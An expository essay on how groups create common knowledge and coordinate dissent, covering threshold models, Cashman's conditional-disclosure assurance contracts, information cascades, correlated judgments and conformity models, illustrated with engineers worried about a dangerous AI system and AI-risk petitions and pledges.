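Smaller groups can create common knowledge through friendships. Chwe imagines four people who will each act if at least two others do, and who tell only their friends that they are willing. First, suppose they stand in a square and each is friends with the two people next to them. Everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves, which is enough. But no one knows whether the person in the opposite corner is willing. If that person weren't, the two friends they have in common would each know of only two willing people, counting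 themselves, and would stay out. No one can rule this out, so no one acts.

Now suppose that three of the four are friends with one another, and the fourth is friends with only one of them. There are still four friendships, but each of the three knows that the other two have heard from each other, so those three act. In an earlier working paper, Chwe (1996) concluded more generally that such cliques create the common knowledge that collective action requires. Casual acquaintances spread news faster, but close friends are more likely to know what their friends' friends think.

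Chwe supports this with Doug McAdam's research on volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi. People with a close friend among the other potential volunteers were more likely to take part, but having an acquaintance among them made no difference. The effect of close friends disappeared in a later analysis that also included membership of organisations such as churches and civil rights groups. Chwe suggests that friendship and membership may both indicate that someone belongs to a group whose willingness to take part is common knowledge. Friendship and membership could also indicate that someone was already committed or that friends had pressured them.

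Long chains of private conversation can sometimes produce a shared understanding without a public event. In simulations by Ye and colleagues, agents who talked only in pairs sometimes ended up with the same idea of what everyone knew. In other runs they split into clusters with different ideas, or lost any shared understanding. They lost it when there were many competing pieces of information and speakers took silence as acceptance. A single shared understanding was more likely when speakers often missed the listener's response and took its absence as rejection. These results come from simulated agents, but they suggest that an organiser shouldn't count unanswered messages as agreement.

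### One person's threshold

In the models so far, people decide at the same time. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considers people who watch others act before deciding whether to join. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 do.

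Then he replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window, but nobody else joins, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

If a share *r* of the crowd has joined, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*), the fraction of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The final number who join therefore depends on whether there is a gap in the thresholds, and the average threshold can be a poor guide to it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that if everyone has a threshold of one person, all are very keen to act but nobody will start.

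A public statement can close such a gap. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If they tell each other that they will join together, each can count on two others, the first rioter and the other person. Three people then riot, and the remaining 97 join one by one, starting with the person whose threshold is 3. Without such an agreement, the crowd stalls partly because its members can only react to what others have already done. This may help explain why Chwe concluded in a working paper that such models overstate how fragile collective action is.

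Macy and Evtushenko found another reason to doubt the fragility. They simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the rest failed. When people made occasional mistakes, acting too early or too late about 3% of the time on average, participation approached 100% in nearly every group within 25 rounds. A few people acting too early were enough to get a group past a gap in its thresholds. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable even with mistakes, because a helpful mistake was less likely with fewer people. Ten engineers would therefore need an explicit agreement more than a crowd of thousands would.

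### Sudden revolutions

Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions, including Iran's and those that ended communist rule in Eastern Europe, take people by surprise. When open opposition is dangerous, people who hate a government pretend to support it. Nobody can see how many others would have to protest before each of them joined in, so a country where one more protester would set off a revolution may look the same as a stable one. A small event can then bring a few people into the open, which makes it safer for others to follow.

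Kuran's account explains the surprise well, but it is hard to test. Researchers can rarely measure thresholds beforehand, and they could fit some set of thresholds to almost any outcome afterwards. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that chance may explain some of these events. In their simulations, groups with too few people willing to go first sometimes began acting anyway because someone acted by mistake.

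Susanne Lohmann's 1994 study compared a model of this kind with the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. Because people marched repeatedly in the same city, she could track turnout over time. In her model, unlike Granovetter's, onlookers learn about the government as well as how many others have joined, because people who take risks to protest show how dissatisfied they are. If turnout is higher than expected, onlookers may conclude that the government is worse than they thought, and it loses support.

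The Leipzig marches are a much better test than a hypothetical example, but turnout figures alone can't show why the crowds grew. People may have learned that others were willing to march, or changed their minds about the government. They may also have decided that marching had become safer, especially after the security forces let a very large march go ahead on 9 October 1989.

Chwe describes a survey by Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern, who found that East Germans with friends in the demonstrations were more likely to have taken part themselves. He suggests also asking whether those friends knew each other. If common knowledge mattered, people whose friends knew each other should have been more likely to take part than people with the same number of friends who didn't know each other.

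### The sailboat objection

Philosophers have questioned whether anyone ever has full common knowledge, even of something in plain sight. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses a case devised by Harvey Lederman. Roman and Columba, who reason perfectly, are on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is too short, pays $100.

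Nobody can judge a height exactly. Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, so for all he knows, it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look 280 cm tall to him. After 20 such steps, the chain reaches 100 cm, where the mast is no longer taller than the test. So they don't have common knowledge that it is taller, although anyone can see that it is, and it seems obvious that the height is public enough for both to press. Lederman goes on to argue that since people's knowledge is nearly always inexact, common knowledge hardly ever exists.

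Bozdag and Roy accept the conclusion about the sailboat but defend a weaker notion from the philosopher David Lewis, which requires people to have reasons to believe something but not to be able to rule out every alternative. A shared situation, such as the boat standing in full view of both players, must give each of them reason to believe that the mast is tall and that the other has the same evidence. If they also reason by the same standards, each has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe the mast is tall, and so on indefinitely. Roman may be unable to rule out that the mast looks 290 cm tall to Columba, but this doesn't give him a reason to believe that it does. Lederman's chain consists only of possibilities that nobody has ruled out, so it can continue past 100 cm without removing anyone's reasons.

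A fact can therefore be public in Lewis's sense without being common knowledge in the strict sense. Bozdag and Roy assume that the players' view of the boat is a suitable shared situation, which is plausible here but would be harder to establish in a large online group. A person can also have reason to believe something without believing it strongly enough to act on it.

Probabilities are more useful for that. In Lederman's game, pressing is worthwhile if the other player is more than 1/11 likely to press, so small doubts shouldn't stop anyone. If the penalty were larger than the prize, each player would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would press, and small differences in what they saw could cause the same failure as in the email game. Economists study this problem using models called global games. A clear public statement helps here because Ana and Ben may read the same test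 results slightly differently, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether Ana said "I will refuse".

### Where the models give no help

Chwe says explicitly that his argument doesn't apply to free-rider problems. To get more households to come to the street's clean-up day, somebody has to change what they gain or lose by coming, for example by criticising those who stay at home. But people may be willing to criticise a neighbour only if others will too, so a public agreement could still help them enforce a rule.

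A public statement may also fail if people agree about the problem but not about what to do. Chwe mentions that many Ghanaians would like to share an indigenous national language but disagree about which one. Suppose all ten engineers say the system is dangerous, but five want to refuse to work on it and five want to go to a regulator. If either plan needs six people, neither will happen, however public their shared worry is. Some might accept their second choice over doing nothing, but they would need to settle on a plan. Shapira's statement had this limitation, since it was a request for people to support a book and its thesis, with no mention of anything they would do together.

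Finally, an accurate count can discourage action if people had overestimated their support. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Publishing the true figure would have encouraged opponents of segregation and discouraged its supporters. If only three engineers are worried and a refusal needs six, a show of hands will end the attempt and may save the three from losing their jobs for nothing.

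A count of people who have acted is harder to interpret. If all ten engineers are worried but each will sign a letter only after five others have, nobody will sign. Someone who sees the blank letter may conclude that nobody is worried, which would make the engineers even less likely to speak. An assurance contract is one way to avoid this.

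## Open letters that publish names only when enough people sign

Economists first studied assurance contracts as a way to pay for things that anyone can use once they exist. A filmmaker who needs $20,000 for a documentary might collect contributions and refund them all if they don't reach that total by a deadline. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed such schemes in 1989, and crowdfunding websites later made them familiar.

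A refund protects backers from paying for a film that never gets made, but they may still be tempted to let others pay for it. In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed also paying contributors a bonus if the campaign fails. Suppose the film needs all twenty of its possible backers to give $1,000 each, and it is worth more than that to each of them. A backer who pledges gets either the film or the bonus, and one who refuses gets neither, so each is better off pledging regardless of what the others do. If the film could go ahead without one or two of them, backers would again be tempted to let others pay.

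### Names instead of money

In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) applies the idea to signatures. His example is a letter in which university faculty state a controversial belief. An administrator collects the signatures in secret and publishes them together once 200 people have signed. If fewer sign, the administrator destroys the letter and the list. Cashman calls this a Social Assurance Contract. Its closest precedent is the information escrow that Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described in 2012, which holds allegations of wrongdoing until other people's reports support them.

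Secrecy matters more for these letters than for crowdfunding, because exposing a dissenter can't be undone, whereas a filmmaker can refund a backer. The letters are also meant to help people who know they agree but are afraid to speak first, which is a different problem from pluralistic ignorance. Ten engineers who all agree may still keep quiet, for example, because the first to speak could lose their job before the others join in.

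### What a signer stands to gain or lose

In Cashman's model, some people will speak out under any arrangement, perhaps because their jobs are secure. He calls them the vanguard. Everyone else who might sign is a marginal signer, and marginal signers all have the same preferences.

A marginal signer gains *e* from having her name on the published statement. She also pays an exposure cost, *c*(*y*), such as a lost promotion, which falls as *y*, the share of the population on the list, rises. Signing the contract costs a further *k*, for the effort of proving who she is and deciding whether to trust the administrator. The contract publishes the names if *y* reaches a threshold, *τ*. If staying out is worth 0, her payoffs are:

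- **Open letter:** *e* − *c*(*y*)
- **Contract:** *e* − *c*(*y*) − *k* if *y* is at least *τ*, and −*k* if it is lower

If too few people join, an open letter leaves her exposed in a small group, while the contract costs her only *k*.

As in the stag hunt, it can be stable for everyone to join or for everyone to stay out. To predict which will happen, Cashman uses a global game, a model in which people have slightly different private information about how favourable conditions are, which he represents by a number called the state. In a better state, both the first group and the total number of people available to sign are larger.

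Say Ana has a slightly inaccurate private impression of the state. If her impression is very bad, she stays out whatever she expects others to do, because even if everyone available joined, they would be too few to protect her. If it is very good, she joins regardless, because the first group alone is large enough. If it is only slightly better than very bad, she stays out because she realises that many others probably have very bad impressions and will stay out. That discourages people whose impressions are slightly better than hers, and so on. Similarly, people whose impressions are slightly worse than very good join because they expect many others to join, which encourages people with slightly worse impressions still. When everyone's impressions are nearly accurate, the two ranges meet at a single cutoff, above which people join and below which they don't.

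Someone at the cutoff knows the state almost perfectly but can't tell whether her impression is more hopeful than other people's. From her point of view, any share of the other marginal signers, from none to all, is equally likely to join. The cutoff is therefore the state at which her payoff, averaged over those shares, is zero.

This argument works only if, in good states, a first group is large enough to trigger publication by itself. Otherwise, signing would never be worthwhile regardless of what others do, and the argument would have no good state to start from. In this model, the contract enlarges a group of people already willing to speak, but can't create one.

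### How much the contract helps

In Cashman's example, *e* is 0.4, *k* is 0.02, the threshold is 60% of the population, and the exposure cost is 1 − *y*, so signing an open letter is worthwhile only if at least 60% of people sign it. The state runs from 0 to 1. Between the worst state and the best, the first group grows from 10% to 70% of the population, and everyone available grows from 20% to 100%.

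At a state of 0.63, for instance, the first group is about 48% of the population and everyone available is about 70%. Under open signing, a marginal signer loses about 0.12 if no other marginal signer joins and gains about 0.10 if all of them do. Her average payoff is −0.009, so she stays out. Under the contract, names are published in about 46% of the equally likely cases, and being on the list is then worth 0.052 on average. Her average gain over all cases is therefore 0.024, or 0.004 after the signing cost, so she signs.

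Participation begins at a state of 0.618 under the contract and 0.643 under open signing. The contract changes the outcome in only about 2.5% of the range of states, because both methods fail below 0.618 and succeed above 0.643. Between those values, the contract raises the public group from just under half the population to about 70%.

The contract helps by sparing people exposure when too few others join, but the effort of signing cancels most of that gain. If signing took almost no effort, participation would begin near 0.5, the first state with enough available people to reach the threshold. The effort is set at 0.02, only a twentieth of *e*, but people must make it even when the contract fails. If it rose to nearly 0.03, the contract would be no better than an open letter. But the example assumes that an open letter takes no effort to sign. If it took the same effort as the contract,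 open signing would begin only at 0.671, and the contract's advantage would more than double.

The contract also helps more when the first group is further from the threshold. In another of Cashman's examples, the first group is 20% of the population, everyone else is available, and the threshold is 70%. The contract then lowers the value of *e* at which people join from 0.40 to 0.31, even with a signing cost of 0.06. He chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't predictions of how much a real contract would help.

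### When it fails or only adds a cost

Publishing names only when enough people sign has no advantage if larger groups are no safer than smaller ones. An employer that can dismiss 200 people as easily as two will not be deterred by a long list, and one that sees a long list as a rebellion may punish the signers more harshly.

The contract is also pointless if the first group already reaches the threshold, because the names will be published whatever the marginal signers do, and the contract only adds the burden of signing. A higher threshold would protect signers more but make the contract more likely to fail.

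Distrust of the administrator is probably a more common problem. The contract could be a trap to collect names for the employer, and even an honest administrator could lose the list. By Cashman's formula, with the numbers in the first example, the contract no longer has an advantage over an open letter once signers see more than about a 1.6% chance of a trap. Few people would trust a stranger's web form that much. They might trust a law firm or union more, and Cashman also describes a system in which several trustees each hold part of a decryption key, so none can read the list alone.

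Some signers may recant, including opponents who signed so they could disown the letter as soon as it appeared. If signers are protected only by others who stand by the letter, the threshold should include extra signatures to allow for withdrawals. Suppose 200 signers must remain, 50 are certain to stay, and up to a quarter of the rest might withdraw. The threshold should then be 250, because 50 plus three-quarters of the other 200 makes 200. If the employer pursues everyone on the original list, the threshold can stay at 200, because those who recant still take up some of the employer's attention.

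### Surveys, counts and ordinary letters

Cashman compares the contract with three other ways to reveal support. One is a "credible poll", his term for a certified anonymous count. The organiser checks that each supporter is eligible, for example through a company login, and publishes only the number.

| | What becomes public | If few people take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Survey** | An estimate or a total | No names appear |
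| **Certified anonymous count** | A verified number of supporters | No names appear, but a low number may discourage people |
| **Ordinary open letter** | Every signer's name | The few signers are exposed |
| **Contract** | All the names together, or none | The names stay secret, and signers lose only their effort |

A certified count may be enough if management will change its policy once it knows how many staff object. It is also safer than any published list. But supporters can't use it to find people to work with, and it isn't evidence that anyone will stand by the view in public. Some employee letters of 2026 combined the two approaches by letting people sign anonymously.

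The contract could also address the worry of Shapira's critic that later signers defer to earlier ones. If the administrator hides both the names and the running total, people can't base their decision on who or how many have already signed, though friends who pass on the invitation may still influence one another.

A campaign can become known even when its signers' names are hidden. In July 2026, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating a petition about slowing AI development. According to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*, Bloomberg reported on it before it was clear how many would sign. If an employer learns of such a letter and no names are ever published, it can conclude that too few people signed.

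### Why someone has to hold the names

In the companion paper, *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Cashman (2026) asks whether people could get the same protection without trusting anyone with a secret list. He imagines a letter with one public signature and four more supporters. To feel safe, the first supporter needs two names on the letter, including their own, the second needs three, and the last two need five each. The first two sign in turn, but the letter then stalls at three names, as Granovetter's second crowd did at one rioter, because the last two would be safe only if they signed together.

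Two supporters could agree to sign publicly at noon, but one might lose her nerve and leave the other exposed. Cashman proves that if such a failure is always possible, and no signer may ever appear in a group too small to protect them, someone must privately collect people's permission before publishing their names together. Once the letter has five names, another supporter who wants to be among at least six can sign publicly without this step.

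Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions, as Cashman partly acknowledges. He assumes that nobody's name appears without permission and that, when people act publicly on their own, one act can always fail without the others failing. His promise that nobody will regret joining means only that the group is large enough for each person to have judged speaking worthwhile, so signers can still suffer retaliation.

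If people will accept a small risk, a public call to act at a set time may work without a secret list, especially in a large group. Suppose 100 people plan to post a statement at noon, each is 90% likely to do so, and they need 80 to be safe. By Cashman's formula, the chance of falling short is at most about 14%. For 1,000 people who need 800, it is at most about two in a billion. These figures assume that people drop out independently, so they don't apply if an employer's threat frightens many of them at once. A contract avoids the risk that others won't turn up, but it creates a list that could leak.

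A contract that works may lead to more visible retaliation. It adds the people who needed the most protection, because they had more to lose from speaking or less to gain. An employer has nobody to punish if fear keeps 100 employees from signing an open letter. If a contract then publishes all 100 names, the employer may punish some of them, even though it is suppressing their views less than before.

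### Conditional pledges in practice

The Free State Project is a conditional pledge that reached its target. According to the project, Jason Sorens, then a graduate student at Yale, argued in 2001 that 20,000 committed activists could change the politics of a small state. Libertarians pledged to move if 20,000 people signed. Reason's *Free State Project Participants* explains that this condition was meant to keep anyone from wasting their time by arriving nearly alone. They chose New Hampshire after 5,000 had signed.

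The Free State Project reached 20,000 pledges in February 2016, and signers then had five years to move, Motherboard (2016) reported. Nearly 2,000 people had already moved without waiting for the target, according to The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016). The Concord Monitor reported that, by March 2026, the project estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 participants had moved. The higher figure is half the number of pledges, five years after the deadline. Some participants may have wanted to live there anyway, or have moved out of frustration with pandemic restrictions elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how many moved because of the pledge.

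The pledge did get thousands of people to promise to move, which is a major commitment, and several people affiliated with the movement now sit in the state legislature. But moving is a separate step that people can put off after the target is reached. Publishing a signed letter is simpler in this respect, because publication is itself the act people agreed to.

Campaigners have also tried a conditional pledge on AI. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a page called *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where people promise to march in Washington for an international treaty if 100,000 others pledge the same. It had 711 pledges in early 2026 and later reached 1,056, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked only for updates. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, the page's designer argued that small protests may achieve nothing, while 100,000 marchers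 would show that fear of AI isn't fringe. The designer hoped that passing 1,000 would make the march seem possible and attract more people. That possible effect is a reason to show the running total, which Cashman's strictest version hides.

Readers of that post raised several difficulties. Some liked the idea of a march but rejected the page's claim that everyone would die. One said they couldn't attend on most days, even with a month's notice. The designer expected most people who pledged from outside the rationalist community to mean only that they'd make a good-faith effort to come. Another reader suggested starting with 10,000 people. Someone else said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000.

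Ordinary marches have gone ahead with far fewer people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a February 2026 protest in London that drew about 300 people at its peak, up from a few dozen the previous summer. Hundreds marched there again later in the year, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. A pledge that waits for 100,000 people could miss this gradual growth, though people can sign the pledge and also join smaller marches.

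*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, is closer to the engineers' case. Employees would promise to stop work on advancing AI for a set number of months if enough people at every leading AI company signed. The proposal suggests first surveying employees on whether they would sign any version of this pledge. The proposed wording does not make the publication of names depend on enough people signing, so early signers could be exposed even if nobody ever stopped work.

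Company leaders have made looser conditional promises. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Unlike an assurance contract, his statement didn't specify who must slow down, by how much or by when. The companies also feared that a more definite agreement among themselves could raise antitrust concerns.

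None of these examples tests whether a secret list helps people express a controversial opinion. The closest evidence that Cashman cites is a 2026 experiment by Luca Braghieri, Leonardo Bursztyn and Jan Fasnacht with 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The students voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports. Publishing votes with names roughly halved the share who voted against inclusion, the unpopular view. When students could instead choose how many others had to vote the same way before their own vote became public, they voted against inclusion nearly as often as in a secret ballot.

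This suggests that a promise of conditional secrecy can make people more willing to express an unpopular view. But each student chose a personal threshold, and other people's votes counted towards it even if those votes stayed private. Cashman's contract would instead publish one list of people who are meant to protect each other. Other researchers have built prototypes of secret petitions and of escrows for allegations, but Cashman says his own design still needs to be built and audited. He leaves it to future experiments to test whether people would trust it and sign.

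## Models in which visible agreement misleads a group

Cashman's contract is for people who already know what they think but are afraid to say so. People who are still making up their minds use public statements as evidence about the danger itself. Several models show how these people can end up agreeing on the wrong answer, even when nobody is lying or afraid.

### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) contains the best-known model of an information cascade. In a version with the engineers, the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each engineer has private test results that are right two times in three. They take turns saying only "dangerous" or "safe", and each hears the earlier answers but doesn't see the test results behind them. An engineer who finds danger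 and safety equally likely tosses a coin to decide which to say.

Suppose the system really is dangerous.

1. Ana speaks first and goes by her own results, so she says "dangerous" with probability 2/3.
2. Ben can tell from her answer what her results were. If his agree, he gives the same answer. If they don't, the two sets of results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Both say "dangerous" with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. Both say "safe" with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. They disagree in the remaining 2/9 of cases.
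4. If both say "dangerous", a third engineer, Carla, works out that danger is now 2.5 times as likely as safety. Contrary results of her own would only halve that to 1.25, so she says "dangerous" whatever her results are. Her answer tells the others nothing new, and everyone after her reasons in the same way. The same happens if both say "safe".
5. If Ana and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Carla starts again in Ana's position.

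Almost every group ends up in a cascade, because the chance that ten people avoid one is about 1 in 1,800. About 29% of cascades (2/9 ÷ 7/9 = 2/7) settle on the wrong answer, however many people join later. An engineer who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so hearing from thousands of colleagues hardly helps.

A majority vote is much more accurate if people vote without hearing each other. With three voters, the majority is wrong 26% of the time, which is less often than a cascade of any length. With 11 voters it is wrong 12% of the time, and with 101 about 0.03%. The vote is more accurate because it uses every voter's evidence, even though that evidence is no better than the engineers'.

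When ten engineers in a row say "dangerous" in a cascade, the odds of danger are only 5 to 2, compared with 1,024 to 1 for ten independent opinions. Hiding the engineers' names wouldn't prevent a cascade, because a running count of the answers on each side is enough to start one.

Who speaks first also matters. If Ana goes first and her results are even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Ben and all the later speakers follow her even when their own results conflict with hers. The group is then right about 67% of the time. If her results are slightly less accurate, Ben trusts his own when the two conflict, later speakers learn from both of them, and the group is right about 76% of the time. A campaign that recruits its most respected signatories first may therefore learn less from later ones.

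Wrong cascades are easy to break because everyone can work out how little evidence they rest on. One public test result, even if slightly less reliable than an engineer's own, is enough to make the next engineer to speak consider their private results again. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues where private signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of groups are in a correct cascade by the thousandth person, rising to 98% if about ten pieces of public information come out along the way. In contrast, agreement that depends on punishing dissenters becomes harder to break as more people join.

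The model also leaves people few ways to correct a mistake, because they speak once and can't explain themselves. Real engineers could ask Ana what she saw. Zollman (2025) notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the group will still eventually reach the right answer if there is always some chance that someone will receive evidence strong enough to outweigh everything others have said.

### How much a list of names is worth

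People who have never heard each other's opinions can still make the same mistakes, for example because they read the same reports. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity. Their errors all have variance *v*, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out, the variance of their average is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

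*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| People on the list | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

1,000 signatories whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. Adding another million would provide almost no more, because the equivalent number of independent signatories, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

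*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much errors overlapped in a panel of nine AI models that classified 1,000 items with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

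The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and readers take a plain average. If some signatories depend less on the shared sources, giving them more weight could improve the estimate. More importantly, a signature is a yes or no, and the formula doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose that on one question in ten, all 1,000 people copy a source that is right two times in three, and that they judge the other questions independently. Any two people's answers then correlate at 0.1, but the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. Eleven independent voters would be wrong 12% of the time, so in this case the formula understates the list's reliability.

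Unanimous lists can mislead more when their members' judgments are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their answers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying scores that determine their answers, all 14 would be wrong about once in 2,000.

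Nobody knows what *r* is for people who sign statements about AI risk, because measuring it would take many similar questions with known answers. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust the length of a list of signatories, but we can't use it to calculate how much to discount a particular list. Even a heavy discount wouldn't mean that the group judges worse than its members. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, calls a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member picked at random, and a group with highly correlated errors can still meet that definition.

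### Scientists who share their results

The engineers would avoid the cascade if they showed each other their evidence. But *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) describes a case in which sharing evidence can mislead a group, because what people believe determines what they study next.

Four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to count slightly against it, which had a 16% chance of happening. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance that the new treatment is better at only 46%. All four now work on the old treatment, and since they already know how well it works, they never learn that the new one is better. If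 the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster but settled on the worse treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where people saw only their two neighbours' results. In a rerun by the blogger jweisber, groups of ten researchers found the better treatment 89% of the time with full sharing and 97% of the time in a ring.

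This effect holds only under quite narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with other parameters. For six researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 53%. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, full sharing succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and also found that the effect of being well connected depended heavily on context.

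Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor general advice. Across these models, though, a group benefits from some disagreement while it is still learning. They suggest that people keep communicating but sometimes test options they doubt. For instance, if the engineers all came to think that a safety technique was useless, one of them could keep testing it.

The kind of information people share may matter more than how many people they share it with. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad (2025) simulated groups of ten scientists who each collected one piece of evidence per round for 100 rounds. In one version they shared their evidence, in another they averaged their degrees of belief, and in a third they said only whether they believed the hypothesis. When the scientists interpreted evidence correctly, only the yes-or-no statements led groups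 to agree on the wrong answer, sometimes when the same scientists would have found the right one without communicating. When some scientists overrated evidence and others underrated it, averaging worked best, and sharing evidence on hard problems could be worse than not communicating.

The yes-or-no groups failed because each listener counted a colleague's statement as new evidence every round, even if the colleague was only repeating others. A careful person would allow for some of that repetition. Still, "I support this" is the kind of message that did worst, so a public statement should be safer if its signatories also give their probabilities and reasons.

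### Simulated people who want to fit in

In the models so far, people say what they think. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model in which people also like to agree with their contacts, and share opinions instead of evidence. Their statements are especially uninformative when one central person is everyone else's only contact. People are more likely to say what they think in a ring, where each person has two contacts.

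Researchers have started to use language models, rather than simple rules, to simulate the people in such models. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran 100 scenarios with 20 simulated people in each, using eight language models. The prompts told 16 of the 20 that they privately objected to a policy, such as a return to the office, that most others seemed to support it, and that they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these objectors conformed in the group discussion. A new speaker then admitted to having doubts and asked whether anyone else did. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios.

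We can't infer from these percentages how often people would conform. The scoring counted neutral statements as conforming, so an objector who said nothing definite counted as giving in. Conformity was still between 52% and 92% without the goal of fitting in and the signs of support, so those instructions weren't the only cause. But the conformity could also come from something people don't share, such as training that makes language models agreeable. The simulated employees also had no jobs to lose, and YS didn't include a matching experiment with people.

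YS suspects that such simulations make social norms look too stable, since real norms sometimes collapse suddenly, as they did when the Berlin Wall fell. That may be right, but famous collapses are a biased sample, because cases where people keep hiding their views rarely make the news. The simulation shows that a hidden majority can stay hidden under these rules, and that the result depends heavily on the choice of language model. It could help researchers choose which situations to test on people.

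### When doubters leave

A group can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forum has nine members, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Once members can see that the average is 50%, anyone more than 25 points below the average feels out of place and leaves. The members at 10% and 20% go first, which raises the average to 60%. The member at 30% is now too far below it and leaves too. The remaining six average 65%.

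An outsider comparing the two averages might think that the members had persuaded one another or that new evidence had come in. The members who stay also no longer hear the doubters' reasons, so they may later change their minds as well.

The average rises only if doubters are more likely to leave than the members who think the danger most likely. If members at 80% and 90% had also left, perhaps to join a protest group that took the danger more seriously, the average would have stayed at 50%. Shapira's critic talked of using LessWrong less, but one person's intention is little evidence of who would actually leave. To find out, someone would need to record members' views and follow up with those who stopped posting.

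The closest formal models mostly concern whom people listen to. Zollman reviews some in which people ignore opinions too far from their own, or are more likely to copy those who already resemble them, and the population splits into separate camps. These models show that separation can produce polarisation, but not that public statements drive doubters away.

### Recording opinions first

The cascade model partly supports the critic's worry about groupthink on LessWrong. Under the model, members could reasonably add their names because others had, even if they had no wish to please anyone. But the model applies only to people whose own evidence is weak enough for a few names to outweigh it, and many members had read about AI risk for years before Shapira's statement. If those members were all wrong in the same way, the cause was probably their shared reading rather than the list. The risk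 of a cascade was greater among the newer members Shapira wanted to reach.

In the cascade, the harm comes from forming an opinion after seeing other people's, so collecting opinions privately first should remove much of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that a group may do better if the first several choices stay hidden until later. If 11 engineers wrote down their answers before anyone spoke, and every later engineer followed the majority, the later ones would be wrong 12% of the time instead of up to 29%. The first 11 couldn't learn from each other before answering, but in this model that would lower each one's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. They could also revise their answers after seeing the results.

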